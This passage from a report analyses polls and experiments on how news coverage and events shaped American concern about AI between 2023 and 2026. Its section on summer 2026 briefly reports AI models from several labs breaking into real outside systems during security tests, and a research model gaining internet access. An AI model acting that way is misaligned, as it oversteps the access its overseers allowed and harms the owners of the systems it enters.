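where Cₜ is the share of people concerned in month t, Nₜ₋₁ is the number of AI stories the month before, and eₜ is whatever the forecast misses. If k is clearly above zero, coverage came first and carried extra information. Researchers then swap the two series to see if concern also predicts coverage. This is a test of Granger causality, the method Towers and colleagues used for Ebola.

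No good American study of this kind has been found for AI. *Setting the AI Agenda* describes research on the subject as limited. The closest American work is by Rafe and Das, who compared AI patents with their search index from 2014 to 2023. Adding patents to a forecast of searches reduced the typical error from 0.320 to 0.295, but the uncertainty range for the second figure is 0.222 to 0.372, so the improvement could be due to chance. They also found no reliable change in the relationship between patents and searches around the major AI releases of 2022. Even a clear result would not have answered the question, because very few people read patents and searching for AI does not show that someone is worried about it.

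The few repeated polls allow only a rough comparison between coverage and concern. Pew's measure of concern jumped between December 2022 and August 2023, while coverage was surging. YouGov's measure of concern about extinction fell between April 2023 and late November 2024, a period in which television coverage of OpenAI declined. Both changes are consistent with coverage driving concern. But Pew's measure stayed level through 2024 and 2025, and its earlier rise could have come from millions of people trying ChatGPT rather than from coverage.

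A proper study of whether news coverage shapes public concern about AI would need a monthly count of AI stories from a fixed set of outlets, weighted by audience and sorted by whether they cover products or dangers. It would also need a poll that repeats the same question every month for several years. The hardest part would be separating the effect of coverage from the effect of events. A major accident would raise coverage within hours and concern within days, so the news would come first even if people were reacting to the accident itself. Researchers could address this by examining weeks when an unrelated story, such as a war or a hurricane, pushed AI out of the news. Experiments that assign people to read different articles avoid the problem, but they don't show the effect of months of ordinary news.

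Gallup's question about the top national problem is poorly suited to measuring how news coverage of AI affects public priorities, because so few people name technology. If a surge in coverage raised the true share from 0.5% to 0.6%, a pollster would need about 86,000 interviews before the surge and as many after it to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the change. That is 86 monthly surveys of about 1,000 people in each period. The Gallup series can therefore rule out a large effect of coverage, but not a small one.

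### Why technology stayed near 1%

Coverage of AI grew about sixfold within months of ChatGPT's release, but the share of survey answers naming technology as a top problem was still around 0.5% or below at the end of 2024. If agenda-setting works as McCombs and Shaw described, with more coverage of an issue leading the public to consider it more important, something must have weakened the effect in this case.

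The kind of coverage is one possible reason the increase had almost no effect on public priorities. A story about a new chatbot or Nvidia's share price gives readers no reason to call AI a national problem. The prominence of business channels and the favorable tone found in several studies support this explanation. Subramaniam Vincent, a journalism ethics specialist at Santa Clara University, told *Columbia Journalism Review* that coverage tends to follow what companies say their technology will do. But about four in ten articles in the six-country study reported some harm, so a sixfold rise in coverage should have brought far more stories about harm, unless their share fell sharply. Product news can explain a weaker effect, but probably not one this small.

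Downs would expect attention to a problem to fade when most people don't suffer from it themselves. McCombs and Shaw's reasoning suggests the opposite, because people who can't observe an issue directly rely on the news to judge whether it matters. People don't need personal experience of a problem to name it in Gallup's polling. In April 2026, 8% named war in the Middle East, which very few Americans had experienced. But a war involves visible deaths and a clear start, and most reported harms from AI have neither.

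The absence of party conflict is a more promising explanation for 2023 to 2025. In Chapel Hill, the news largely passed on what the candidates were emphasizing, and on AI the parties gave voters little to disagree about. In 2025 Pew found Republicans and Democrats equally concerned about AI. The environment was in a similar position in the 1990s, when, according to an article in Resources, it was a "settled" issue that only 2% of people in one poll named as a problem in their community. The issue had been prominent in the early 1980s, when many people thought two of President Reagan's appointees were not committed to protecting the environment. But by September 2026 the parties' voters disagreed about the pace of AI development, and Gallup's technology category was still at 1%. Disagreement among voters was evidently not enough to raise that figure, though open conflict between party leaders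 might have a larger effect.

Competition from other issues clearly helps explain why few people name AI in Gallup's polls, since respondents give few answers and the leading problems take up most of them. But the small number of answers can't be the whole explanation, because AP-NORC's December 2025 poll let people name five problems and technology made up no larger a share of all answers than in Gallup's.

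AI may also compete with other issues for space in the news. Ryazanov and colleagues found 842 articles a month after ChatGPT's release, or about one and a half a day for each site. Their search probably missed some, but the figure suggests that AI was still a small part of what these sites published, even during the surge. Agenda-setting depends on how much coverage an issue gets compared with other issues. Even after a sixfold increase from about seven articles a month per site, AI may still have had too little coverage compared with inflation and immigration for many people to think of it first.

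## Events followed by changes in concern

Some of the AI events reported in the news between 2023 and 2025 may have changed public opinion. The simplest way to check is to compare a poll from before an event with one from after it, but few of these events had polls close enough before and after for this to work well.

### What a before-and-after comparison needs

The two polls should put the same question to the same kind of sample, shortly before and shortly after the event, with no rival event in between. Otherwise the effect of the event is mixed up with other things:

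change between polls = effect of the event + existing trend + effects of other events + differences between the polls + chance

Sampling error can hide real changes in concern. If two polls each interview 1,000 people and about 45% are concerned, the margin of error for the change between them is 4.4 points, or 5.7 with the design effect of Annenberg's survey. If an event made one American in thirty newly worried, the change would be within the margin of error.

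Pollsters also tend to write questions in response to events, so there are no earlier results for comparison. Our World in Data notes that most surveys of opinion on AI cover a single point in time. Even repeated surveys can miss a reaction. Pew asks its main question about once a year, so a two-month scare could begin and end between surveys.

### From ChatGPT's release to the extinction statement

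OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Two weeks later, concern in the Pew Research Center series was only one point higher than in 2021, perhaps because few people had tried the product yet. Concern rose to 52% over the following eight months.

Greater exposure to news about AI does not fully explain that jump. According to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, concern rose by 16 points, to 47%, among people who had heard a lot about AI, and by 19 points, to 58%, among those who had heard only a little. The share who had heard a lot grew by seven points, but this group was less worried, so its growth would have held the national figure down.

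Personal experience is also a doubtful explanation. Morning Consult's *TechPulse 2023* (2023), a May 2023 survey for the Stevens Institute of Technology, reports that adults' self-reported knowledge of AI and frequency of interaction with it had hardly changed in two years. Many people use AI without noticing, but those who had been frightened by using ChatGPT would presumably have known they were using it.

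There are no usable polls for comparing concern before and after the pause letter of March 2023. YouGov (2023) first asked its question about AI ending the human race on April 3, after the letter appeared. Support for a six-month pause was 69% in that poll and 61% about a week later, when YouGov repeated the question with the same wording. This drop is weak evidence that the letter's influence soon faded, because only about 330 people saw that wording the second time and the questions before it had changed.

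The extinction statement, published on May 30, has the most closely spaced before-and-after polls of any event in the period. Rethink Priorities asked people on April 14 how much they worried about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives, and asked again on June 2 and 3. The share answering "not at all" went from 27% to 24%, and "a fair amount" went from 21% to 24%. Rethink Priorities calculated that a randomly chosen June respondent would be more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent 52% of the time, counting ties as half. A result of 50% would mean no change.

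The statement therefore had little or no immediate effect on everyday worry. It may have affected beliefs about extinction more, but Rethink Priorities changed the format of its extinction question between the two polls. The April poll also came after the pause letter, so comparing the two polls can't show the letter's effect. Pew's 14-point rise occurred over a period that included the spread of ChatGPT, the launch of competing chatbots, both public warnings and extensive news coverage, and no poll separates their effects.

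### Sam Altman's dismissal and DeepSeek's release

OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, and reinstated him within days. YouGov (2023) happened to ask its extinction question on November 20, during the crisis. The table shows the answers alongside others in the series, including those from YouGov (2024), MarketingProfs and YouGov.

| Poll | Very or somewhat concerned (%) | Events since the previous poll |
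|---|---|---|
| Apr 3, 2023 | 46 | – |
| Nov 20, 2023 | 43 | Extinction statement, Altman's dismissal |
| Mar 2024 | 39 | Altman's return |
| Nov–Dec 2024 | 36 | Presidential election |
| Mar 2025 | 37 | DeepSeek's release, change of president |
| Jun 2025 | 43 | – |

Concern fell from 46% in April 2023 to 43% during the crisis in November, while the share who were "not at all" concerned grew from 17% to 23%. The drop in concern appears to be part of a slow decline to 36% at the end of 2024, since a straight line between the April 2023 and end-of-2024 figures would pass through about 42% at the time of the November poll. The crisis may have slightly delayed that decline, but without a poll from the weeks before it, an effect of a few points can't be detected. Many Americans probably saw the dismissal as a company dispute.

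The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. R1 was cheap to use and performed nearly as well as the best American models, and a week later its success set off a sharp fall in technology shares. Concern about extinction barely changed, rising from 36% before the release to 37% in March.

A different YouGov question offers only weak evidence of an effect from the DeepSeek release. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025, but it had been 42% in March 2024, so the rise roughly reversed an earlier drop. The share then kept rising, to 41% in April and 47% in June, long after DeepSeek had stopped being front-page news. Donald Trump's return to the White House, on the same day as the release, could also explain some of the change.

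### Lawsuits, layoffs and electricity bills

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and other lawsuits followed that autumn. The main repeated polls include no pair suitable for measuring whether these cases changed public concern. Pew's polls before and after them were a year apart, in June 2025 and June 2026, and asked about AI in general. National concern rose from 50% to 52%. If the lawsuits had alarmed parents, concern should have risen most among people aged 30 to 64, who include most parents of teenagers. Instead, it rose by eight points among adults under 30 and three points among those aged 30 to 49, and fell by five points among those aged 50 to 64. A question about children and chatbots might well have given a different result.

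Polls provide better evidence about the layoffs that employers or journalists linked to AI in late 2025, and whether concern changed depends on whose job the question is about. General expectations hardly changed. Before the layoffs, YouGov found that 44% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the economy and 13% a positive one. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 47% expected negative effects on society and 16% positive ones, and described the results for the economy as similar.

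Workers' fears for their own jobs grew. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of employed adults who were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. The nine-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance, even if each poll reached only 600 workers. Gallup found a similar rise of seven points over a year. The timing fits the layoffs, but it also fits the arrival of AI at more workplaces during the same eleven months.

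Disputes over data centers have the clearest before-and-after polling on a specific harm, environmental damage. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 3,424 adults from July 2026, conducted with the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute. In the poll, 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 38% to 60%. The share of all adults who thought AI would do more to hurt than help the environment rose from 33% to 47%.

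Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*, attribute much of the 12-point increase to Democrats, among whom high concern rose from about half to about two-thirds. If Democrats are roughly two-fifths of adults, they account for about 7 of those points, and high concern among everyone else must also have risen, by around nine points.

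The AP-NORC trend measures environmental concern but not anger about electricity bills. The 2026 poll also found that a majority were highly concerned about data centers' effects on local electricity prices or water supplies, but Labow gives no earlier figure for this. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% named job loss. That result also comes from a single point in time.

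### Opposition to data centers

About six in ten Americans in the July 2026 AP-NORC poll supported limiting the number of new data centers, including most Democrats and most Republicans. In Annenberg's surveys that year, the share of people opposing new data centers in their own area rose 12 points in four months.

Ramakrishnan and Sanders cite a Pew analysis showing that 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas, while most planned ones are in rural areas. They also cite a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projection that data centers could use 11.8% of the country's electricity by 2030. A single large site can strain a small town's water supply, even though the industry's national water use is modest.

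Despite support for limits, half of adults told AP-NORC that data centers would be at least somewhat beneficial for technology and jobs. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to see benefits. Distance from data centers also matters. A retired Republican in Jacksonville, Florida, who had seen none in her neighborhood, told the Associated Press that the subject "hasn't come across my desk".

### Sudden events or slow exposure

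If sudden events drive concern about AI, it should jump after them and then fade as people stop paying attention. Concern should instead grow gradually, starting with the people and places AI affects most, if personal exposure drives it.

The jump in 2023 fits the first pattern better. It took less than eight months, too little time for AI to have changed most people's working lives. Workers' fear for their own jobs also held steady. YouGov found that 35% were concerned about losing their jobs or having their hours cut in July 2023, and 34% or 35% in each of three later polls through June 2025. The slow fall in concern about extinction after April 2023 also looks like a reaction wearing off. Pew's measure did not fall, however, so the events of 2023 may have left people with a lasting unease about AI in general but only a temporary fear of extinction.

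The share expecting AI to be bad for society rose by 13 points between December 2024 and June 2025, while workers' fears for their own jobs stayed level. The share of workers expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31%. Slow exposure does not explain this pattern well. No single event explains the rise either, since it continued over several polls.

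From late 2025, changes in concern more closely match people's exposure to AI. Workers became more worried about their own jobs, and opposition to data centers grew as more communities faced proposals for them. The Argument found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two where AI is already most common. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, a guest of The Argument, nevertheless worries that it would take a crisis to make AI a leading issue for the public.

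Frequent use of AI has no consistent relationship with worry about it. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In June 2025, however, weekly users were more optimistic than others about AI's effect on society, with 51% expecting a positive effect and 27% a negative one. Young people use AI most and were the most afraid of extinction in 2023, so age may explain part of the 2023 result.

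A long, gradual rise in worry would also favor exposure as the explanation. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) reports that the share of respondents choosing a statement about AI's "significant risks to my quality of life" over one about its benefits grew from about 33% to 49% by January 2026. But the report dates the first figure to 2020 in its text and to August 2023 in a chart note. The rise took either more than five years or less than two and a half, so it is hard to use as evidence of a slow trend.

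### The incidents of summer 2026

The most dramatic events came after most of these polls. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, as it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). OpenAI, Meta and Google also acknowledged break-ins by their models. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

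Pew's survey ended on June 28 and AP-NORC's environmental poll on July 24. The worry they recorded therefore owes nothing to these disclosures.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is better timed. YouGov interviewed 1,401 registered voters from September 18 to 21, after Anthropic's disclosures, and reported that concern was rising quickly. The poll can hardly have captured a reaction to OpenAI's second pause, which began on the third day of interviews. It is also hard to compare with some earlier polls, such as YouGov's poll of August 28 to 31 (2026), which included adult citizens whether or not they were registered to vote. Registered voters tend to be older and to follow politics more closely, so the results of two such polls could differ even if no one had changed their mind.

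Views on the pace of AI development, a rough check on concern, show no jump. In May, before the disclosures, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast, 27% about right and 2% too slowly. In September, AP-NORC found 64%, 27% and 8% (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). The pollsters and samples differ, so the seven-point drop probably means little. But if the break-ins had alarmed a large part of the public, the share answering "too fast" should have risen.

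However, "too fast" was already the majority view, and someone who gave that answer in May could have become much more frightened by September and still given it. The high levels of fear about human survival in September's polls may reflect such an increase. A firm conclusion would require responses to the same survival question from the same kind of sample in June or early July.

### The midterm campaign

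Ortutay and Sanders report that data centers had become a prominent issue in major races before the November 2026 elections. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. Democrats won both houses of Congress.

Analysts differ on AI's role in the election. WilmerHale emphasizes how prominent the issue had become and expects it to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also notes that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups favoring safety rules did well.

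Those results are weak evidence of why people voted as they did. Campaign groups choose whom to support, and in a landslide a group that backed more of the winning party's candidates would do well even if no voter had thought about AI. Transformer's view that AI rarely decided votes also fits the pre-election polls, in which about 4% of voters made AI one of their top two issues. Voters also had little reason to choose a party because of AI, since Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. A dispute over a planned data center can give voters more reason to choose between candidates, who may take opposite sides on a visible local project.

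The campaign may have influenced opinion even where it did not decide votes. Candidates who link AI to electricity bills give people already unhappy about prices a reason to worry about AI. But environmental concern grew before the main campaign season, and candidates may have taken up data centers because voters were already angry about them.

### Whether a party gap opened

In 2023 Republicans were, if anything, more worried about AI than Democrats. The table shows the percentage of each party giving the more worried answer in several polls. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* gives the party figures for the AI Policy Institute's poll.

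| Date | Pollster and answer | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2023 | AI Policy Institute: AI could threaten humanity | 75 | 78 | −3 |
| Aug 2023 | Pew: more concerned than excited | 46 | 59 | −13 |
| Jun 2025 | Pew: more concerned than excited | 51 | 50 | +1 |
| May 2026 | YouGov: AI is moving too fast | 77 | 68 | +9 |
| Sep 2026 | AP-NORC: AI is moving too fast | 76 | 54 | +22 |
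| Sep 2026 | YouGov: the risks are very serious | 53 | 29 | +24 |

Only the two Pew rows repeat a question, so the exact size of the later change is uncertain. But YouGov asked about AI ending humanity in both periods, and liberals were three points less concerned than conservatives in 2023 and 17 points more concerned in 2026.

The political gap in general concern about AI probably opened late. A study by the website Clearer Thinking, which used data from October 2025 according to its technical write-up by Travis M., found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern. If that result and Pew's from June 2025 are right, most of the gap appeared within the following year.

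The change of president in January 2025 may have reduced Republicans' concern about AI, since they were less worried in Pew's 2025 survey than in 2023, when Joe Biden was president. Trump later opposed slowing AI development, arguing that this would give China an advantage, which gave Republicans a reason to associate calls for caution with their political opponents. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in September 2026, so attitudes to the president and to AI could now easily influence each other.

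Polls conflict on whether the left or the right changed its views in 2026. On the pace of development, Democrats gave nearly the same answer in May and September, while the Republican figure was 14 points lower in September. On extinction, conservatives were as worried as in 2023 and liberals were more worried. The extinction comparison is better evidence because the other uses two different pollsters. It also shows why comparing national figures before and after an event can mislead. If an event worries liberals but not conservatives, the national figure will change by only about half as much as the liberal figure, and if it pushes the two groups in opposite directions, the national figure may not change at all.

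## Experiments that show people news or arguments about AI

Polls taken before and after an event can't separate its effect from everything else that happened in the same weeks. Experiments can, because a researcher decides at random who reads an article about AI and who doesn't. On average the two groups are then alike in age, politics and prior knowledge, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the article must be the cause:

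effect = average answer of readers − average answer of non-readers

These experiments are artificial. Participants are paid to read an article that many people would otherwise scroll past. They usually answer questions minutes later, with no other news competing for their attention. These conditions tend to make effects look larger than they would be in ordinary life. But by 2024 even the participants assigned to read nothing had lived through more than a year of heavy AI coverage, so an experiment could measure only the effect of one more article.

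### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction from AI distract people from harms it already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people from the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans.

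Three groups of participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group's headlines were all about existential risks, another's were about immediate harms, and the third's were about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone.

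Participants then rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely it was to cause a given problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up two things, and from the second experiment on they also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The table shows the effects of the existential-risk headlines. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce an effect at least that large, adjusted for the number of tests.

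| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | Feb 2024 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | Jun 2024 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | Jun 2024 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | Feb 2024 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | Jun 2024 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
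| Capability to cause immediate harm | Jun 2024 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May 2024 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Jun 2024 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May 2024 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Jun 2024 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. The average answer rose by 0.25 on a five-point scale, equivalent to one reader in four moving up by one point. This is a weaker result than a rise in expected extinction would be, because people can think AI could cause a catastrophe without expecting it to happen.

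If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, they should have lowered ratings of those harms. Six of the seven effects are positive, though most are small enough to be due to chance. The exception is a drop of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in June. The June result is compatible with a drop of about 0.2 points at most. Participants in June also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

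This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people less worried about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about distraction, because participants did not have to choose between harms. Newspapers and legislatures have limited space and time, and critics mainly object to what gets left out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, likewise concludes that the result is evidence against individuals being distracted but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

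Another version of the argument holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which then takes attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the first step and offers ChatGPT's success as a simpler explanation for the investment. An experiment on how headlines affect readers can't settle that dispute. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

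### How framing affects support for AI

Framing means presenting the same issue with emphasis on one aspect, such as progress or danger. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested framing on 1,936 American adults from a probability-based panel in March 2020. All participants read a definition of AI. One group then read a sentence saying that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems (the "social progress" frame). A second group read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" frame). A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither.

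The researchers combined questions about developing, funding and banning AI into a support score from 0 to 4. The average was 2.59 with the progress frame, 2.41 with the Pandora's box frame, 2.55 with both and 2.50 with neither. Only the difference between the progress and Pandora's box frames was statistically significant. The Pandora's box frame, which warned about the end of humanity, lowered support by 0.09 points compared with no frame, a difference that could easily be chance.

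Bingaman and colleagues also showed some participants pictures. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves but seemed to strengthen the effect of a sentence with the same message. Support was highest (2.70) among people who read the progress frame and saw images of Alexa and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among those who read the Pandora's box frame and saw villainous AIs from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films.

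Longer messages can have larger effects. In a May 2024 experiment by Palm and colleagues, some people read a mock news article of about 400 words on either AI's benefits or its risks. On a seven-point scale, the article on risks made expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care and other areas 0.80 points more pessimistic, while the article on benefits made them 0.40 points more optimistic. The article on risks also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, and the article on benefits did not reduce it.

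Those figures may be biased because Palm and colleagues removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, while the control group had no article to read. This left 829 and 877 readers in the two article groups, compared with 1,330 people in the control group. If the groups started out equal in size, about a third of the readers were removed, and the more patient people who remained may have had different views to begin with. Comparing the two article groups with each other is safer because the same rule applied to both. They differed by 1.2 points, far more than any difference Bingaman and colleagues found with single sentences.

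Bingaman and colleagues suggested that messages might also work better if they described risks to individuals, as research on nanotechnology had found. A newer study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), is consistent with this. It tested messages on 1,063 respondents, and those about jobs and children did best, while those about existential risk did worst. The researchers work for organizations that include the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State. They want to mobilize the public on AI governance, so they have a stake in the subject but also a reason to find out which messages work.

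Other tests have tried to change what people think AI is. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes research with 8,255 people in the United States between December 2022 and August 2024. In a test of several definitions of AI, 21% of participants said their understanding had changed. The two most effective definitions made people more aware that AI detects patterns in data and less focused on the idea that it is conscious. This could change which dangers people think of, even if it doesn't change how worried they are overall.

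### Articles and videos tested without a control group

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organization that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, ran some of the earliest tests of real news items. In April 2023 it showed each of 350 Americans one of seven articles or videos, with 50 people per item. Before and after, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. The Observatory counted a participant's awareness as increased if they mentioned AI only afterward or ranked it higher than before.

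By this measure, awareness rose among 52% of those who saw an item from *The Economist*. The figure was 48% for items from CNN and CNBC and for a *Time* essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky that called for shutting AI development down, and around 30% for two Fox News items. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale, and the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. In an earlier round in December 2022, with American and Dutch participants, the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

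The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets have more influence, because more than 80% of participants had some trust in the outlets that did best, compared with less than two-thirds for Fox News. But with 50 people per item, each awareness figure has a margin of error of 13 or 14 points. The items also differed in length, format and argument, so trust is only one possible explanation.

A bigger weakness is that no control group answered the questions twice without seeing an item in between. People who list causes of extinction, read an article about AI destroying humanity and then list causes again can easily guess what the researcher is looking for. Even so, around half the participants or more did not add AI or move it up their list, although only about 12% had named it beforehand.

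The Observatory did not measure how long the changes lasted. It has cited research suggesting that about half of such changes persist, but that figure comes from studies of newspaper op-eds. More direct evidence comes from *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, an early test that did have a control group, published on the blog Slate Star Codex. Reading a long essay on AI risk changed people's opinions by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two-thirds of that change, or a third of a point, remained a month later.

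Answers to the Observatory's question also changed much faster in an experiment than in real life. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share of Americans naming AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. Over more than three years of news after the 2023 test, the share rose by 22 points, while a single article or video raised awareness among 30% to 52% of participants within minutes. The two measures differ slightly because the experiment also counted people who ranked AI higher. The later surveys each drew about 300 people from Prolific, so they don't represent "the US public", and the Observatory doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful on its own.

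### A public talk at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions at the end. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event, and matched the answers of 89 people who completed both surveys.

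The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

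People who had heard the least about the subject raised their estimates the most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average increase of 12 points. The average increase was 10 points among those with moderate familiarity and 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. This pattern fits the idea that arguments most affect people who haven't heard them before, though the least familiar and expert groups were both small.

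The share agreeing that reducing the risk should be a global priority was already 93%, so it had little room to grow. It rose to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

The audience's median answer before the talk was 50%, compared with 5% on a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The researchers were not asked to assume unimpeded development, which accounts for some of the difference, but people who attend a talk with this title on a weekday evening are probably more open to its message than most. Forty people completed only the first survey. If those who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the measured change would be too large.

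The study also had no control group. Some people might have raised their estimates because they had spent an hour thinking about the question, or because they felt they should after listening to the speaker. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure may have played a part, which anonymous answers reduce but don't remove. Soares both made the case and helped measure its effect, and he is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about this risk.

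### When real outlets publish on random dates

The strongest evidence that news coverage changes public discussion comes from an experiment that was not about AI. Researchers can rarely randomize what the news media publish, and outlets competing for readers may follow the public's interests as well as shape them, as King noted in a 2018 talk.

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, ran an experiment with 48 mostly small American outlets between 2014 and 2016. Groups of these outlets published articles on agreed subjects on dates the researchers chose at random. Because the dates were unrelated to other events, if people discussed a subject more after the articles appeared, the articles were the likely cause.

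Twitter posts about the broad policy area increased by 13,166 over the week, equal to 62.7% of a normal day's volume. A normal day had about 21,000 posts, so the increase over the whole week was about 9%, which is still a lot for a few small outlets. The increase was similar across groups of the population.

This experiment avoids the main weaknesses of the survey experiments because nobody had to read the articles, other news competed with them for attention, and the researchers tracked the response for days. It supports one step of the agenda-setting hypothesis, that coverage gets people talking about an issue.

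Whether talking about an issue leads people to rank it above others remains untested. Even if every extra post had come from a different person, only about one American adult in 19,000 would have written one, and a poll of 1,000 people could not detect a change that small. People who post about politics also probably follow the news more closely than most. The effect might be larger for AI than for familiar subjects such as jobs because fewer people have settled views on AI, or smaller because fewer people see AI as a political issue. Twitter has also changed a lot since 2016.

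### Few experiments measure where AI ranks

Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Only about 31 (12.4%) used survey experiments, while nearly 60% used ordinary surveys. The experiments described above mostly measure how worried people are, how likely they think a harm is, or how much they support AI and its regulation. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rate the importance of other societal issues, but their article focuses on AI's risks and benefits.

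The Observatory's question comes closest to measuring salience, because people have to think of AI themselves. But the question is about human extinction, so AI competes with answers such as asteroids and pandemics, whereas in Gallup's question it competes with inflation and immigration.

Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to read about AI or about something else, waiting a week or more, and then asking Gallup's question. Without the delay, people might name AI only because they had just read about it. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in the share who name AI, the researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1% would take about 4,700 in each. Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments had enough participants in total for either test.

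## Forecasts of how many Americans will call AI the top problem

Since late 2024, several groups of forecasters have predicted how many Americans will name technology or AI when Gallup asks for the country's most important problem. So far they have expected a faster rise than Gallup has recorded.

### The AI Digest survey

The largest set of these forecasts comes from AI Digest's survey about AI progress over the coming year, which ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. Binksmith and colleagues recruited its 421 respondents mainly through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks.

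The respondents were not typical of the public. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, though four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. People with these views have an obvious reason to expect the rest of the public to start worrying about AI soon.

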